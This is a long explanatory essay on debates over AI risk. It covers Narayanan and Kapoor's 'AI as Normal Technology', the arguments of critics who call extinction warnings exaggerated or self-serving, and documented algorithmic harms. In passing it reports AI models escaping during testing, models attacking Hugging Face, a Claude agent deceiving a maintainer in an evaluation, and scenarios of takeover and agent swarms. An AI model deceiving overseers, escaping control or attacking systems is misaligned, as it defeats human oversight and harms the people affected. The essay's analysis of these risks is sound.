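Early adoption is slow because people can have a tool without using it much. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan cited a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI and an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electric factory. Before electricity, a factory had one massive steam engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the steam equipment with electric equipment, left everything else as it was, and gained little. Electricity was valuable because it could carry power to wherever a machine needed it, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, along a production line, instead of around a central engine. But this meant redesigning the building, hiring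 and training people differently, and giving workers more autonomy. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains still hardly appeared in the productivity statistics. Most of the delay came from the time it took to reorganize factories, so a better dynamo would not have shortened it by much.

Narayanan expects AI to follow the same course. In his keynote he said that the adaptation stage had not really started even in software engineering, where programmers adopted AI early. He speculated that companies might eventually build their own software instead of buying it, and that such changes would take decades.

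This is also why recursive self-improvement worries Narayanan less than it worries Christiano. An AI that designed a better AI would speed up the first stage and leave the others largely as they were. For example, Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trials, which often take thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Even if a superintelligence designed a cure for cancer, as people expect, more computing would not make the patients in those trials respond faster.

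The argument that AI will spread slowly because adoption takes time works well for benefits but less well for harms. A hospital adopts a drug when doctors trust it, whereas a computer virus spreads without anyone deciding to adopt it. Nobody at Hugging Face had to learn a new workflow before OpenAI's models could attack it. Some harms, such as a bioweapon, would still require slow physical work. But stopping a runaway system depends mostly on security and little on how quickly people learn to use AI.

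Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that a person can consistently accept one set without the other. The economic arguments are about barriers to diffusion, while the safety arguments rely on the claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Anyone who cites the electric factory as a reason not to fear extinction is therefore using an economic argument to support a conclusion about safety.

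### Intelligence and power

People who warn about superintelligence often place animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above the others. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence isn't defined well enough to compare species, let alone measure them on one scale. They also think AI's effects depend on its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on its intelligence. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

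Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. An AI system's growing capabilities give it more power, and that power then puts it beyond human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so people have to intervene at one of the two steps. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they work on alignment so that it will not use its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that much power, with measures such as restricted access and monitoring.

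In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized" because the usual comparison between AI and people leaves out people's tools. They would compare an AI system with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent. Chess is an exception, since a human playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they attribute this mainly to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

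Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the savanna without pressure to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that he was still treating human ability as a fact of biology. They argued that nobody would expect a person brought from the savanna to the present to predict an election. Modern forecasters can do so because they have polls, training and computers, and better AI would improve their forecasts too.

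Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not bring power by itself; a brilliant prisoner, for example, is still confined. But when they compare an AI system with people who use AI, they assume that the people's AI will act in their interests, and alignment researchers are not sure that it will. If humans are powerful because of their tools, an AI system with the same tools could become powerful too. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since it is why they want to restrict AI systems' access to tools. However, companies give agents access to email, code and other systems because it makes the agents more useful. The distinction between intelligence and power shows where to put safeguards, but it isn't evidence that companies will put them there. Narayanan also made their case in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show released a month after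 Coxon's warning.

### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" caused so much confusion that Narayanan and Kapoor used part of the guide to explain that they had not meant "nothing to see here, move along". Narayanan has since said that AI is nothing like a hammer or a toothbrush, and that he expects a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

A normal technology can still be unpredictable. Narayanan and Kapoor write that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had social effects that nobody could work out from the technology alone. AI companions and the delusions that some chatbot users develop surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened when the two were writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published forecasts in 2021 that proved very accurate about the technology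 but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions need to be able to react quickly to effects they did not foresee.

A normal technology can also do a lot of damage. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists things that are normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. His examples of that chaos are American meatpacking and coal mining, the second of which killed many miners. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality, surveillance and concentrated power unless people act. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are far more important than AI takeover.

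Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, but some readers think they expect AI to stop improving. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. They found this strange, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. This protects the theory from hasty refutation, but it also means that only evidence about use, work and accidents can test it, and that evidence arrives more slowly.

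Some critics think "normal" is the wrong word. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions, and asks how anyone could call that normal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful, general-purpose technologies, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

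Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more of AI than the phrase "incremental advance in computing" suggests. They do see continuity with earlier computing, and describe a "ladder of generality" on which each new method lets people get a computer to do more kinds of task with less effort. Machine learning was one such step, because programmers could supply examples instead of working out the rules themselves. But they also expect AI to redefine nearly all work, as industrialization did, with a growing share of jobs consisting of instructing and supervising AI systems.

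The historian Lee Vinsel comes closer to the incremental view. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and even calls it boring. That may be accurate about adoption so far, but a legislator who heard only this might leave the laws as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think society will get the benefits of AI only through hard work and "painful choices".

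### Is the thesis too weak to dispute?

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis. They argue that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. This holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They call the thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological.

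That raises the question of what they have ruled out. They answer that the thesis is worth stating because a rival worldview contradicts it, and people who hold that view find their own premises just as obvious. In the original essay, they said they were "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". This is candid, but they still have to defend the claims that make up the worldview, some of which are weaker than others.

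Almost nobody denies that there are steps between a laboratory result and its effects on society. The claim that risks arise at deployment and not during development goes much further. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, and Christiano's takeover scenario also begins inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that testing a model or using it internally is already a kind of deployment. That would preserve the claim, but the public would no longer have the decades to adapt that factory owners had, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before any hospital considers buying it.

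theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a human can do, but better. If it can, it's almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for humans, and if it can't, it's almost a tautology that some will. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this. They allow that machines may one day do every task that humans do today, but they expect people to move on to new tasks, above all the supervision of AI. theahura sees no reason why AI could not do those tasks as well, "including manage other AIs". The authors can answer that people should keep that job even if a machine could do it, because supervising AI is how they stay in control, and that businesses will mostly want to, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors. At this point their prediction no longer depends on what AI is unable to do. It depends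 on what people will refuse to hand over.

Legal scholar Paul Ohm, in a June 2026 review for Jotwell, thinks the phrase "normal technology" is valuable because it puts the burden of proof on those who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything in the history of technology. He also likes that it "erects a very big tent" over people who disagree about much else. He includes himself among them, since he would have liked more discussion of the power of a few technology companies. Such broad support helps in politics, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is correct, because people can agree that AI is normal out of a desire for stronger rules against bias without endorsing a theory of how slowly technology spreads.

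Ohm's point about the burden of proof is reasonable as a starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that people should expect AI to follow familiar patterns unless there is specific evidence otherwise. theahura thinks that evidence now exists, and that the burden has moved to anyone who claims there is something AI cannot learn to do. Who bears the burden may depend on the question. Firms have often taken decades to reorganize around a new technology, so anyone who expects AI to break that pattern should have to explain why. But no past technology has redesigned itself. Thompson makes this point with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

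### Median outcomes and rare disasters

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they aim to describe "the median outcome" and have not tried to put probabilities on it. The median is the middle case, with half of the probability on better outcomes and half on worse. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise turned out like electricity, the median outcome would be something like electricity. The same would be true if the chance of extinction were 40%. Hubinger could therefore accept everything they say about the median without changing his estimate. People also take precautions against outcomes they don't expect, as most homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

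"AI as Normal Technology" replies to the worry about rare disasters in other parts of its case. It describes catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks it discusses, questions whether anyone can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy, and recommends precautions that would help whichever view is right. If those arguments are good, they answer Hubinger without relying on the claim about the median.

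In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* because each is a coherent whole, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". This implies that the plausible futures fall into two separate groups. The median is then a poor summary, because it describes one group and leaves out the other. A policymaker would want to know what the second group looks like and how much it would cost to prepare for it.

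### Beyond the horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people remain in control, and they decline to say what comes next. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it made sense to think about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They think people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once the world they describe has arrived. Ohm takes this as a reason not to write laws against the dangers of superintelligence yet, since they would probably target the wrong things. He notes that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive, not laws against the harms AI does now.

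They say they stop there because they reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. They argue against fast takeoff separately, on the grounds that the real bottlenecks are external, so their reasoning isn't quite circular, though it looks that way to someone who fears a fast takeoff. But the horizon adds no support to their case, and a reader who is unconvinced about the bottlenecks has no reason to accept it.

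The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also assumes plenty of time. About a century passed between the early steam-powered factories and the first power stations, and steam engines could not do the research that led to electric power. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is even roughly right, waiting for a clearer view could leave very little time to act on it. Preparation does not always require a detailed forecast, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody knows what might sink them.

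Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They want governments to be ready to change course. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They are writing a book on the framework for publication in 2027.

Narayanan's statements about self-improvement have become more conditional over time. He told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that self-improvement, if it came, would not be an exception to the historical patterns. In a footnote to the guide, he and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote, he said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example.

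Narayanan told the same audience that he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement, a term he thinks people use for very different things. At one extreme, an AI system tries out many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he dismisses as a glorified version of what automated tools have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects progress mainly on qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less on creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

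In September 2026, Narayanan responded on Substack to a chart Anthropic had published of how much of its research work AI was doing. He argued that the chart did not imply that an intelligence explosion was near. Even if AI did every task that anyone could specify, he wrote, humans would still do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He called this human bottleneck a good thing because it gives people enough points of contact to oversee the process. But he added that "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement with no humans in the loop, could break the balance, and that it is arguably a better target for regulation than limits based on computing power.

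This is a change of emphasis for Narayanan. In the essay, he and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. But a rule against closed-loop self-improvement would govern how companies develop AI, before anyone outside them had adopted the result. Narayanan still doubts that such a loop would produce a superintelligence, but he now thinks governments should pay attention to the loop, as do many people who expect a superintelligence.

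## The case that extinction warnings are exaggerated or self-serving

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who warn of extinction have the wrong theory of how technology changes the world. Harsher critics think the danger is imaginary, or that the people who talk about it have something to gain. In September 2026 these critics included the president and vice president of the United States and the head of the world's most valuable company.

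Most critics of extinction warnings use some mixture of four arguments: that AI is a tool people can switch off, that nobody has explained how it would kill everyone, that earlier panics about technology came to nothing, and that fear benefits AI companies. These arguments don't all support the same conclusion, since a panic can be sincere and a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

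### "Hoax", "Trojan horse" and "0%"

According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Trump posted on September 14 that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad about it was "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu reported that Trump phoned Huang later that day during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

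Vance was suspicious of the AI companies asking for regulation, though he did not deny the danger. Rupar (2026), a journalist who posted his words the same day, quotes him as saying it felt "a little bit weird" and like "a bit of a trojan horse" that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them". In a longer version of the remarks, which 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) took from CBS, Vance also said that AI obviously brings risks as well as benefits. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he told Americans they "should not be scared".

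In a CBS interview that Hong reported, Huang said of 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He called such predictions irresponsible and said the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know their motives.

Huang's claim is only about 2030, and many people who warn of extinction would agree that extinction is unlikely by then. Hubinger estimated a risk of more than 10% within ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly across the decade, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%, and a critic could reasonably think even that far too high.

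But calling extinction "very unlikely" leads to different decisions than putting its probability at zero. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, and governments spend a great deal to prevent much smaller disasters. Someone who really assigns a probability of zero also can't revise it, whatever the evidence.

Huang probably didn't mean it that literally. He told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and that companies should assign engineers to them. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that he had earlier said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina's headline dates that remark to August, but the article seems to place it in the All-In interview of September 14. If so, Huang hardened his position within days. Either way, his advice makes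 sense only if a company could lose control of its AI.

According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang also told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less agrees, having called such numbers a wild guess. But the same objection would apply to an estimate of 0%.

### A tool with an off switch

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI is a tool made of code that people build, own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told The New Yorker the same year that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that an advanced system would still run in a data center with an off switch, and that developers would not build a design they found unsafe.

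Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, but developers don't have to build one into software. That is a good answer to the fear that a machine will become conscious and decide it hates people. But the usual argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't require hatred or even consciousness. It requires a system that keeps working toward a goal when people try to stop it. The Claude agent that deceived a human maintainer in the UK evaluation did something like that on a small scale.

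An off switch helps only if the owner notices the problem, can reach every copy of the system and is willing to stop it. The owners of today's chatbots meet these conditions fairly well, but no single owner could shut down a swarm of agents that had spread across other people's computers. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and his company builds AI agents, but the off-switch argument doesn't cover the case he describes. George Pitcher, an Anglican priest and former journalist who thinks the alarm is hysterical, concedes in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) that controlling AI's bad actors is more complex than "turning it off at the wall".

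People may also be unwilling to switch AI off because it is useful. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, written after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the technology analyst David Moschella objected to the comparison with pandemics because a virus is something to eradicate, whereas AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He preferred the comparison with climate change, since fossil fuels are also useful and their harms build up slowly. That comparison is better in some ways, but it is hardly reassuring, because people have known for decades that burning fossil fuels is harmful and have found it very hard to stop when so much depends on them.

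Huang's microwave comparison has a similar problem. A microwave oven shuts off when someone opens the door because engineers designed it to and American regulators require it. If AI is like a microwave, that is a reason to build in safeguards and have somebody check them.

Lind (2026) argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that there is no "one" AI, only tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defense, and that existing laws can deal with each use if legislators modify them where necessary. This is convincing for a program that reads medical scans, but less so for a general-purpose model that can also write a contract and break into a server. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were not a product in any particular sector at the time.

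Some versions of the argument also depend on a forecast. Moschella wrote in 2023 that general machine intelligence surpassing humans would not happen "for a very long time, if ever", which would leave plenty of time to decide what to do. Three years later, Christiano thought there was a serious chance of it within a year. LeCun was among those who doubted that current machine-learning techniques would produce human-level intelligence, according to a March 2025 report by the news agency AFP, carried by Fortune (2025). If he is right, the danger is further away, but that is little evidence about whether people could control a system produced by some other technique.

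### No explanation of how everyone dies

In a June 2023 letter, Andrew Ng wrote that he understood AI risks such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but did not see how AI could lead to extinction. Because he respected several of the scientists who had signed the statement, he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to speak to people who might be able to explain how it could happen and to report what they told him.

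Three years later, anonymous staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind made the same complaint, telling the BBC that the extinction warnings were vague and lacked a concrete pathway, according to a summary in Linford (2026), *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*. Coxon and Hubinger had written as though they spoke for the people building AI, but these interviews show that not everyone building it agreed with them.

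The number of employees on each side is much harder to estimate. The July letter asking the government to help pace AI development had more than 1,100 signatures from company staff by Lichtenberg's count and roughly 1,400 by The Next Web's. Yet an employee could sign it without believing that AI threatens extinction, since the letter was about the speed of automated AI research. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, which is also compatible with many views about how bad the outcome might be. The doubters gave no names, so outsiders can't tell whether they work on frontier models or on something unrelated. Neither group is a random sample, so neither is a reliable guide to what the industry as a whole thinks.

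Christiano has described how an AI takeover might unfold, and Vermeer's team at RAND set out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. The complaint that nobody says how AI would cause extinction is therefore out of date. It is a fairer criticism of the warnings that went viral, such as Coxon's, which predicted very powerful systems but did not explain how those systems would kill eight billion people.

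People who worry about superintelligence often reply that they don't need a detailed mechanism. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and would have to be a grandmaster to predict them. That is sound, but the analogy assumes that an AI would be trying to beat people, as a grandmaster is known to be trying to beat an amateur, and this is part of what the critics dispute.

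The demand for a mechanism is also slightly unfair. Critics can call a general answer vague, and they can usually find an unlikely step in a specific one, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. For the same reason, a specific scenario is always less probable than the broader danger it illustrates. Still, a warning with no mechanism gives governments nothing to guard, and it should persuade people less than one that identifies, say, a laboratory process that someone could monitor.

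Moschella tries to make the fears specific by dividing them into twelve and answering each separately, which he thinks makes AI less frightening. For many of them he offers at least a partial solution, such as better data for biased systems, offline exams for cheating students, and hotlines between governments for autonomous weapons. His method works on problems that resemble earlier ones, but he offers no solution to the last fear, that AI systems will go rogue and take control, which is the fear the 2023 statement was about. He dismisses it as "the stuff of science fiction" and says there is little evidence for it.

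### False alarms

Huang says of AI doomers that "their track record is literally horrible". Andreessen argues that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. Ng, summarizing the argument, cites cases from the website Pessimists Archive, including fears that novels would corrupt the young, that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds larger alarms, such as the population bomb and peak oil, and notes that none of these catastrophes happened.

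Most technological scares of the past two centuries did not come true, which is evidence that warnings of extinction from AI are exaggerated too. People are bad at predicting what a technology will do, and frightening stories spread easily. False alarms still happen. According to Linford, a viral scare about self-replicating bots in September 2026 rested on an account that nobody had verified.

The skeptics' individual examples help their case less than the overall pattern does. CSIS mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, when Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths; the World Health Organization has estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overestimated the toll, but a deadly pandemic did follow, so the prediction is a weak example of a false alarm.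 Lind's comparison of AI fears to a "Covid panic" has the same problem, because a government can respond badly to a virus that is still killing people.

Pitcher gives two examples of predicted disasters that did not happen. The first is SATAN, a 1990s program that searched computer networks for security weaknesses. People predicted that it would cause fraud and chaos in the financial markets, and Pitcher says neither happened because SATAN was "a controlled tool". But its developers gave it away on the internet in 1995, so control can't be the explanation. The second is the Millennium Bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, which many people expected to crash aircraft at midnight on December 31, 1999. Pitcher, who worked on the problem in the British government's Cabinet Office, writes, "None of that happened because we were on top of it." If so, people prevented the disaster by acting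 on the warning, so it was not a false alarm.

A record of false alarms should at least separate dangers that never existed from dangers that people prevented. The two look the same afterward, and critics who count both as panics make the warnings seem less accurate than they were.

The old panics may also be the wrong comparison. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looked for fears of technological apocalypse from the age when coal was the only industrial source of power, and found hardly any. Intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the possibility that coal would run out and industrial civilization would end with it, but the public barely noticed. If that is right, people do not automatically predict the end of the world when they meet a new machine. They worry about babies, morals and jobs. Fear of human extinction is more recent, and nuclear weapons gave it a reasonable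 basis.

No one can look back on a warning of human extinction that came true, because no one would be left to do so. Anyone alive will therefore see a perfect record of survival, whether the past risks were tiny or substantial. Near misses and smaller accidents are better evidence of how dangerous a technology is, and AI now has some of those.

Both sides have made bad predictions about AI. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong, and that working there makes them less reliable. But skeptics have also been wrong about how fast AI would improve, as Brookings was in 2025 about AI agents doing AI research. The predictions that matter most here can't be judged yet, including Coxon's, which has a deadline of 2030.

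### Who gains from fear?

Critics who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what those motives are. The writer Mark O'Connell argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Pitcher suspects that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news. Ahmed, in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026), thinks the companies want restrictions on smaller rivals, which is roughly Vance's Trojan horse argument. Huang has suggested that some of the talk generates business for cybersecurity firms, and that the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts called the September alarm a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

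The argument that extinction warnings help companies raise capital is partly right. Fortune's report described how predictions of human-level AI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and electricity, and many researchers it covered regarded those predictions as marketing. However, investors are attracted by the claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful, which a company can make without adding that AI might kill people. Most heads of large technology companies have made it that way. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos has called them overhyped. If fear of extinction were a good way to sell AI, we would expect the biggest sellers to have used it more.

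There are signs that extinction warnings are bad for business, so it is not obvious that a company trying to raise its valuation would issue them. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes the labs as being in "full panic" because the public dislikes AI and despises data centers. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei called for slower development, since a slower buildout would need fewer chips and less construction. Sacks demanded that Anthropic's planned public offering be delayed until Coxon's claims had been investigated.

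The argument that AI companies want regulation because it would give them an advantage is more plausible. Complying with a complicated law costs a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, so a law can help an established firm even while burdening it. Trump's vice president thought the executives were seeking such an advantage, but Trump attacked them on the same day for the opposite reason. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would drive them into bankruptcy. Both men could be right only if the companies expect weak rules. That suspicion has some historical support, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on them.

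Sam Altman's record is consistent with either sincere or self-serving warnings about extinction. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" he did not mention extinction. By September 2026 he was again saying that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Perhaps he believed the warning all along and played it down when his company needed investors. A cynic would say that talk of danger attracted money and talent to a new safety-minded laboratory and became inconvenient once there was a product to sell. Neither explanation shows how dangerous superintelligence is.

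### What a motive can show

A motive can make testimony worthless, but it cannot make it false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. Here "odds" means the chance that the danger is serious divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is serious) / P(warning, if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of serious danger. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was serious, the reader should stay at 5%. A critic who proves that the executive profits from fear has shown that the reader should ignore the warning, but not that the reader should lower the estimate to zero. If someone is four times as likely to speak out when the danger is serious as when it isn't, the reader should move to about 17%. These numbers are only an illustration,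 but they show why it matters what a speaker loses by giving a warning.

Some of the people who warn of extinction have given something up to do so. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the risks freely. They may have gained attention and influence, but it is hard to explain either decision as an attempt to raise a company's share price. Linford argues that when the leading labs agree on a warning that would protect their lead, their agreement is better evidence of shared interest than of danger. That is a fair point about the labs' chief executives, but it doesn't apply to Bengio or others who have no lab to protect.

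A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Ball makes a better argument on this point than most of the critics. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and he thinks these men now seem to believe it themselves. On this account, people who have spent years being told that they are building the most powerful technology in history come to think so, and journalists defer to them because they built it. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on epidemics, war or government, and a reader should discount the warnings accordingly. But these people do know a good deal about whether they can control their own systems, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning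 a superintelligence falls within his expertise.

The skeptics have interests too. Nvidia supplies the chips for most of the AI industry and would sell fewer if the industry slowed, so Huang would have reason to play down the danger whether or not it was real. Andreessen invests in technology companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and had much to lose from rules on who may have them. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom, with its data centers and rising stock market, as his own achievement. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) sees Vance's half-skeptical manner as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. The Pentagon official Emil Michael, who dismissed Coxon's warning as part of a "doom loop", works for a department that is in court with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

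Huang's own 0% estimate should persuade nobody by the standard he applies to the AI companies. Ng's doubts in 2023 deserve more weight because he admitted he might be missing something and gave reasons that people could check.

Pitcher says the Millennium Bug was "quite good for our budgets". His team gained from the scare, but by his own account the work prevented the disaster. Motives are more useful for judging the rules that companies propose than for judging the danger. According to 凤凰网, Amodei asked for independent oversight of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry and an international agreement. None of these is a request to escape existing law. But an agreement between competitors to slow down might well need an exemption from antitrust law, so Huang's charge has some basis, and legislators would have to examine any such exemption closely even if they were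 certain that AI was dangerous.

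## The case that extinction talk hides present harms

Huang and Andreessen think extinction warnings make a useful technology look dangerous. Other critics think AI is already doing serious damage, and that the warnings help companies avoid blame for it. These critics want more regulation, so they disagree with Trump and Huang as well as with Coxon. They include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who responded to the pause letter in 2023, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In June 2023 Whittaker called the extinction scenario a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" and said it was drawing attention away from the problems regulation needed to solve.

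Some experts were making this complaint before ChatGPT came out. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, they worried that stories about superintelligence distract from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, made a milder version of the complaint. It accepted that people shouldn't dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, but warned that these scenarios could "smother the momentum we need to develop critical guardrails".

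Gary Marcus has held a version of this view for years. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Between the letter and the statement, he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, as TerraDaily reported.

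In September 2026 Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character and thought Coxon's posts had usefully revealed what people inside the companies believe. But he doubted that those people understand much about the world beyond their technical field. He estimated that the people he calls "Doomers" had raised close to a billion dollars, or more, and wrote that none of the safety work they sponsored had produced a working solution to the core problem. Marcus does not expect AI to kill everyone, but a month later he warned that it would cost lives and that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

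### Harms on record

The best-documented harms come from organizations that used software to make decisions about people. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to help choose which childcare benefit claimants to investigate, and it counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In the United States, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. It found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

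Health care and policing have similar cases. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to security footage.

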